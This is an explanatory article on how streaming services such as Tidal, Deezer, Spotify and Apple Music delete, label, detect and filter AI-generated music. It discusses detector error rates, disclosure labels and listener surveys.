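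Someone who generates a thousand pleasant piano pieces for sleeping and labels each one as AI-generated is producing music in bulk, but isn't deceiving or defrauding anyone. Fraud doesn't require AI. A good band's manager can buy fake plays for songs the band wrote and recorded itself, and most fake plays on Deezer seem to go to tracks that aren't AI-generated.

Some music that people call slop arguably has none of these faults. Breaking Rust's profile on Tidal identified it as AI-generated country music, and its songs have had millions of plays on Spotify. Tubefilter (2026) reports that the organisation SlopTracker accuses 49 AI uploaders of taking about $2.5 million from real musicians because people listen to the uploaders' tracks instead. Musicians have good reason to dislike losing listeners, but that is a complaint about competition, and better or more honest AI music would make the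 competition worse for them.

Iovine's reply, that crappy music already exists, addresses only the first fault. The streaming services don't try to judge quality much. Spotify says it tries to keep "spam, slop, or low-effort content" out of its recommendations, but a song that took little effort can still be good. Most of the services' rules concern the other three faults or how the recording was made.

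### Which services delete AI music

Spotify first said in September 2025 that it had deleted 75 million spam tracks in the previous twelve months, as Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reported. The figure doesn't count AI music as such, because spam can include duplicates and artificially short tracks that people made without AI. Headlines can easily give the impression that most services are removing AI music, and much of that impression comes from this figure.

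Spotify repeated the figure in October 2026, in a statement that also covered its new AI labels. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) reports that Spotify had also stopped recommending more than 50 million slop and spam tracks. According to Tubefilter, which quotes the company, Spotify usually tags such tracks and stops recommending them, and deletes only "egregious spam".

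These were the main services' rules in early December 2026. A dash means the service has no known rule of that kind aimed at AI music.

| Service | Deletes | Withholds royalties | Hides from recommendations | Labels | Lets users filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | AI tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months | For fake plays only | Fully AI-generated tracks | Yes, since June 2025 | Promised by the end of 2026 |
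| Spotify | Egregious spam, whether AI or not | — | AI Personas, spam and slop | AI Persona badges, voluntary AI credits | — |
| Tidal | Fraud and impersonation; all fully AI-generated tracks from 9 December | For fully AI-generated tracks | For users who choose the filter | Yes, since July 2026 | Yes |
| Bandcamp | Music made wholly or substantially by AI | — | — | — | — |
| Apple Music | — | — | — | Promised for late 2026 | — |
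| YouTube Music | Imitations of a person's voice or face, if that person's request succeeds | — | — | Realistic synthetic content | — |

SoundCloud is more welcoming. It has partnered with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and music, and with Moises, according to *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026). Gray Area's *Five Streaming Services and Their AI Music Policies* adds that musicians want SoundCloud to be clearer about what it may do with the music they upload.

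Some of the promised measures hadn't arrived by early December. Deezer announced its filter on 13 October, and Wendel explains that it will remove fully AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from a user's search results. There was no sign of it yet, though Deezer had a few weeks left to meet its own deadline. Apple also hadn't yet introduced its visible label when Boles compared the services on 24 November.

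Deezer's rule could remove about as much music as Tidal's ban, although it sounds much milder. Tidal found that 96 percent of the tracks it had tagged as AI-generated got no plays in three months. Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks by August. If 80 percent of those went unplayed for six months, Deezer would delete over 33 million, more than Tidal expects to remove.

Deezer, by contrast, lets an AI track stay if people play it. But it keeps AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists, which makes them harder to find, and then deletes the ones nobody plays. Deezer hasn't announced the same rule for human-made tracks, millions of which also go unplayed. The rule makes sense as a way to clear out bulk uploads, but it isn't a neutral test of whether anyone would have liked the music.

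In June 2026 Tidal defended keeping AI music available, saying that artists should have "the freedom to create with AI tools" and that listeners should choose for themselves. It stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated recordings, added an "AI" label and let users block the labelled tracks. Accounts differ on when the payments stopped. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* gives 29 June, the day Tidal published the policy, while Tidal told 404 Media that the royalty change would take effect on 15 July. Tidal probably adopted the rule in June and began enforcing it with its AI detector in July.

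Less than five months later, Tidal decided that this wasn't enough and banned music made entirely by AI. It said that AI music had made up 43 percent of deliveries over the previous 90 days and more than 60 percent on 6 November. In *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, Houghton (2026) calls Tidal the first major streaming service to introduce such a ban. Tidal expects to finish deleting the existing tracks by the start of 2027 and to turn away 80,000 to 85,000 new ones a day.

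Boles noticed that Tidal had tagged about 27 million tracks, two million fewer than it expects to delete. New tracks may account for part of the gap, since roughly 1.2 million more would arrive between the announcement and the deadline at the rate Tidal gave.

Boles also argues that Tidal loses very little through the ban, because hardly anyone plays these tracks. That seems right for the 96 percent. For the rest, GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) points out that the ban takes away a choice listeners had under the June policy. Listeners who know that Breaking Rust is AI-generated and still want to hear it will have to use another service.

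Bandcamp, where musicians sell their music directly to fans, introduced its ban in January 2026. The ban is broader than Tidal's because it includes music made "substantially" by AI. According to the law firm CMS, Bandcamp appears to rely on people reporting tracks and staff reviewing them, which would be hard with 90,000 tracks a day.

### How detectors recognise AI music

Deezer's detector looks for small flaws that song generators leave in their audio. Deezer says that people usually can't hear these flaws, that recorded music rarely contains them, and that each generator leaves its own kind. The detector can therefore often identify the generator that made a track. Tidal attributes 94 percent of its tagged tracks to Suno.

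One likely source of these flaws is the decoder, which turns a song generator's codes back into sound, normally in several stages. Suppose the last stage turns 8,000 numbers a second into 32,000, using the same calculations each time to produce four new numbers from each old one. If the third of the four tends to come out slightly too high, that error repeats 8,000 times a second and adds a faint tone at that frequency. Listeners can't hear the tone over the music, but software that measures the strength of each frequency can detect it. A generator whose decoder has different stages would leave traces at different frequencies.

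This method looks for the trace a generator leaves, so it doesn't depend on whether the song is good or sounds machine-made. But it has three weaknesses.

**Editing.** If an uploader raises the whole track by a semitone, the faint tone moves from 8,000 to about 8,480 cycles a second, which the detector may not check. Compressing the file can remove the tone, because compression discards sounds that people are unlikely to hear. Wu and colleagues found that both edits can fool even Deezer's detector. A company can make this harder by training its detector on edited tracks, but uploaders can then try another edit.

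Deezer says it can add practically any AI music generator to its detection system if it has examples of that generator's output. It also says it has made progress on recognising generators it hasn't studied. Detectors could still become less reliable when a company replaces its generator's decoder, until they are updated.

If a producer puts a generated string part under their own drums, bass and vocals, the traces of AI generation are quieter and the other instruments partly cover them. A detector might still find them by separating the instruments first. But somebody would then have to decide how much AI is too much, and measuring the audio can't settle that. Generated strings that play throughout a song might matter less to it than a ten-second part that contains its most memorable melody.

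Detectors could also mistake human performances for AI-generated music. Programs that separate stems or clean up noise use neural networks to rebuild audio too, so they might leave similar flaws in those recordings. If Paul McCartney could set off a detector by using software to restore an old vocal, the detector would be responding to audio processing rather than AI generation. Nobody appears to have published error rates for recordings like these, or for partly generated tracks in general.

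Tidal gave these limits as its reason for acting only against fully AI-generated recordings. It told 404 Media that a track counts as fully AI-generated only if AI made every component. In its *AI Policy*, as it stood before the ban, Tidal conceded that some tracks that are 99 percent AI-generated might remain unlabelled, and said that it would extend its rules to "substantially" AI-generated recordings as detection improves. On paper, an uploader could avoid the rule by adding his own tambourine recording to a Suno song, though the detector might still flag the track.

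Spotify relies less on detection. It said in October that detection has limits and "will only get harder as generative AI evolves". It combines several detectors with other evidence, such as how people upload tracks and how listeners respond to them. This should work better against spam than against a single AI song, because uploading 5,000 tracks in a week is suspicious no matter how someone made them.

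### How many human tracks a detector would flag

Even a small false-alarm rate affects many musicians when a service checks every track. If 90,000 human-made tracks arrive each day and the detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, it makes 90 mistakes a day. Companies that make detectors claim considerably lower rates. Deezer says it wrongly flags less than 0.01 percent of human-made tracks. Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French music research institute, according to Boles's summary of reporting by Music Business Worldwide. Ircam Amplify's chief executive gives a false-alarm rate below 0.02 percent.

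| False-alarm rate | Mistakes per day among 90,000 human tracks | Mistakes per year | Mistakes in a catalogue of 200 million human tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (for illustration) | 90 | about 33,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.02% (Ircam Amplify's upper limit) | 18 | about 6,600 | 40,000 |
| 0.01% (Deezer's upper limit) | 9 | about 3,300 | 20,000 |

The last column matters because a service that wants to delete the AI music it already hosts has to check its existing catalogue. It could easily avoid most errors there by exempting anything released before song generators became widely available, but errors on new uploads are harder to avoid.

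Both companies sell their detectors, so they have a reason to publish flattering figures. The tests by Wu and colleagues support Deezer's claim that its detector is good, but a rate measured on ordinary human recordings may not hold for unusual ones. Heavily processed electronic music is worth testing separately, but there seem to be no published figures for it.

Deezer reports missing about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks, so about 180 of the 90,000 uploaded each day would go undetected. Uploaders who edit their tracks to avoid detection should have a much better chance of getting through.

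To reduce mistakes further, Deezer tags whole albums instead of individual tracks. This could help with a ten-song album, because the detector has ten chances to identify the music as human-made. But Deezer has tagged about 14 million albums and detected about 42 million tracks, or roughly three tracks per album. Many of these "albums" must therefore be singles, and tagging a single as an album adds no protection against mistakes.

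The harm from a mistake depends on what the service does next. A musician whose work is wrongly labeled as AI-generated may lose some listeners and a lot of goodwill. If Tidal deletes her record, she also loses its income there, and fans may assume she lied. Boles found no appeals process in reports about the ban and wanted Tidal to publish one before the deadline.

Under its earlier policy, Tidal had an appeal form for people who "did not use AI to create the recording". A producer who used AI for the strings and performed everything else couldn't truthfully claim that, even though his record wasn't wholly AI-generated. If Tidal keeps the form, it should change the wording, because AI-assisted records are probably among the most likely to confuse a detector.

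### Labels that rely on the uploader

If software can't measure how much AI went into a record, streaming services can ask the people who made it. Spotify supports a standard for disclosing AI use in song credits, developed by DDEX, the body that sets formats for exchanging music data. The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles* reports that sixteen distributors and record companies signed up at launch. Universal and Warner indicated support but didn't join the first group.

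Spotify shows these disclosures as AI Credits, which are voluntary. Spotify said in August 2026 that it was receiving tens of thousands of them a day. Because a credit can be specific, it suits a producer who used AI for one part of a song better than a label covering the whole song does. But people who want to hide their use of AI can leave the credits blank.

Apple Music introduced voluntary disclosure tags for AI content in March 2026, then told its suppliers on 20 August that they must use them wherever AI made "a material portion" of the content. Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, reports that the tags cover compositions, artwork and videos as well as recordings. Tagged material will eventually carry a visible "Made With AI" label. Apple also has a tool for checking suppliers' declarations, according to Belfiore (2026), in *À son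 tour, Apple Music durcit le ton*, so suppliers who don't disclose AI use may still be caught.

"A material portion" covers far more music than "every component". An AI-assisted record that Tidal would leave alone could therefore get the same label on Apple Music as a song someone made from one typed sentence. "Made With AI" would be true of both, but listeners wouldn't learn much about either from it. Alston reports that the industry is also developing separate "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" labels. These would be more informative, though people would still argue about which label some songs should get.

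Tidal will reject tracks that suppliers declare to be entirely AI-generated, so anyone who uploads AI music in bulk now has a strong reason not to label it honestly. The ban will remove honest suppliers' tracks first, and Tidal will have to rely on the detector to find the rest.

Spotify's most visible label, the AI Persona badge, describes the artist rather than the music. It tells listeners that the artist on a profile may not be a real person. Artists could declare this themselves from 11 August, and Spotify also reviewed profiles itself, starting with those above certain audience sizes. The badges started to appear in mid-September, and by 20 October thousands of profiles had them. Spotify doesn't recommend these artists by default, but it may recommend them to people who follow AI Personas.

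The rule covers names and images that appear to represent a photorealistic, AI-generated person. Timbaland's AI singer TaTa would presumably qualify, even though people wrote her lyrics and Timbaland supplied the demos. A cartoon band probably wouldn't. In theory, a real singer could release only unedited Suno songs without getting the badge. PPC Land (2026) notes that the badge's meaning is narrower than it first appears.

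This still deals quite well with the kind of deception that made The Velvet Sundown famous. There is usually a clear answer to whether a singer exists, but often not to whether a song is "mostly AI", as Spotify noted when it announced the badge. Spotify also lets artists appeal and shows listeners whether it or the artist supplied the information.

YouTube requires people to disclose altered or synthetic content that looks or sounds real, and it lets them request the removal of AI imitations of their face or voice. That would help a singer whose voice somebody had cloned, such as Olivia Dean, more than a guitarist worried about generated guitar parts.

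### What listeners want

Listeners mostly want AI music to be labeled, and they object more to fully AI-generated songs than to the use of AI in production. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), the largest recent survey, polled 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Deezer, which commissioned the survey from the polling company Ipsos, promotes its own AI labels, so it had an interest in finding that people want them.

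In the survey, 54 percent of respondents thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45 percent found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks. These figures come from different questions, so the same person could accept AI for mixing and reject it for a whole song, as many musicians do.

The 45 percent is fairly encouraging for Dre, though it isn't a majority. "Produce" is also vague, so some people may have imagined software adjusting the volume of the drums, while others may have imagined it writing the drum part.

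Listeners can accept AI in production and still want to be told about it. Eighty percent agreed that both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music should carry clear labels. In France, support was slightly higher for labelling AI-assisted music (90 percent) than fully AI-generated music (88 percent). The difference is too small to mean much, but the figures suggest that French listeners, at least, want AI assistance disclosed too. Iovine's "closet AI producers" would be withholding information that most people say they want.

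In 2026, only 37 percent of Americans agreed that AI is a valuable tool to help musicians create, down 17 points from the year before. That statement is close to Dre's description of AI as "a new tool for creativity". Across all eight countries surveyed, 35 percent agreed. Brazilians were far more positive, at 61 percent, and Brazil was also the country where the most people believed they had listened to a fully AI-generated song. Hearing more AI music therefore can't by itself explain the American result.

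The share of Americans who thought AI would play a significant role in making music fell by 11 points to 51 percent, while the share who thought it would reduce creativity rose by 4 points to 69 percent. The survey doesn't establish why. Dre's explanation that people fear learning new things seems weak here, since people can learn to use a chatbot and still dislike AI songs. Overall use of AI rose over the same year, and 84 percent of respondents across the eight countries had used it at least a few times.

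In an earlier American survey by the music data company Luminate, people also viewed fully AI-generated songs more negatively than AI help with lyrics or vocals, according to Michigan Public. About a third were indifferent to AI music, a large group that can be easy to miss in surveys commissioned to measure concern.

Many people save AI songs, probably without knowing what they are. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then looked at more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October and found at least one such track in the libraries of nearly 57 percent. The two groups were different people, and new Deezer subscribers may not be typical. A single AI track in a library of thousands was also enough for a person to be counted.

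### The blind test that 97 percent failed

News reports often repeat a figure from Deezer's 2025 survey, that 97 percent of people couldn't tell AI music from human music. Deezer (2025) had Ipsos play three tracks, two fully AI-generated and one real, to 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 between 6 and 10 October that year. Participants had to decide for each track whether AI had generated all of it, and 97 percent "failed".

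Deezer didn't explain what counted as failing. If people had to get all three tracks right, 3 percent is surprisingly low. Tossing a coin for each track would give a pass rate of one in eight, or 12.5 percent, about four times as high.

One possible explanation is that people assume music is human unless something sounds wrong. If they couldn't hear any difference and called each track AI 19 percent of the time, the chance of labeling both AI tracks and the real one correctly would be 0.19 × 0.19 × 0.81, or about 3 percent. Participants may also have had a "don't know" option, or the real track may have sounded unusually artificial. With only three tracks, the choice of tracks could have a large effect.

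The test is still good evidence that a convincing AI track can fool most people on a casual listen. It doesn't show that 97 percent of people would fail with any selection of songs, or that nobody could learn to do better. Deezer could find out more by playing each person twenty tracks and reporting separately how often people labeled the AI tracks and the human tracks as AI.

CMS uses the result to question whether Bandcamp can enforce its ban through user reports. The worry is reasonable, but users can judge a track by more than its sound. They can also check whether the artist has ever played a concert or released forty albums last month. These clues work best against bulk uploaders, so Bandcamp is more likely to miss a careful musician who releases one generated song.

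Labels are useful because listeners can't always hear whether music is AI-generated. Of the 2025 participants, 52 percent felt uncomfortable about being unable to tell. The others didn't mind or weren't sure, and a label would do them no harm.

### Which rules would affect Dre

If Dre uploads his own music to a song generator, the services' treatment of the record depends on what he does with the result:

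| Service | He replays an AI idea himself | He keeps a generated string part | He releases a generated version unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | No effect | No effect | AI label, no recommendations |
| Spotify | Voluntary credit | Voluntary credit | Voluntary credit |
| Tidal | No effect | No effect | No royalties, then deletion |
| Bandcamp | Probably no effect | Allowed unless AI's share is "substantial" | Banned |
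| Apple Music | Tag if AI wrote a material part of the composition | Tag if the part is material | Tag |
| YouTube Music | Probably no effect | Probably no effect | Label if it counts as realistic synthetic content |

SoundCloud would be unlikely to object to any of them, given its partnerships with AI companies.

Tidal's rule is the harshest, but it would rarely affect Dre. The rule covers recordings, and Tidal says in its policy that it will take no action over AI-generated compositions, so Dre could have a violinist play a melody that Suno wrote. He could also keep a completely generated backing track if a rapper recorded a verse over it, since a person would then have made one component. Most of the records he produces include rapping or singing.

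The same definition could work against him if he released an instrumental. If he had AI arrange his own melody and chords and released the result unchanged, Tidal could delete it. Someone who typed a one-sentence prompt and added a tambourine part they played themselves would have a better case for keeping their track up. A rule about who performed the sounds is easier to enforce than one about who made the musical decisions, but it sometimes favors the less creative person.

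Spotify would keep recommending Dr. Dre's music in all three cases, as long as the track wasn't spam. Listeners know who he is, and the AI Persona badge is only for artists who may not exist.

Apple Music's rule is the most likely to affect Dre, given how he probably works, because it covers AI-assisted records and doesn't depend on a detector to find them. His song would be marked "Made With AI", but the rule wouldn't stop people from hearing it or cost him royalties. Dre doesn't seem embarrassed about using AI, so he may not mind. Producers who "just don't want to admit it" would have more reason to worry, since their record companies must now declare any material use to Apple. However, a record company can only declare what its producers tell it, and a producer who has kept quiet so far could decide that his generated string part wasn't material.
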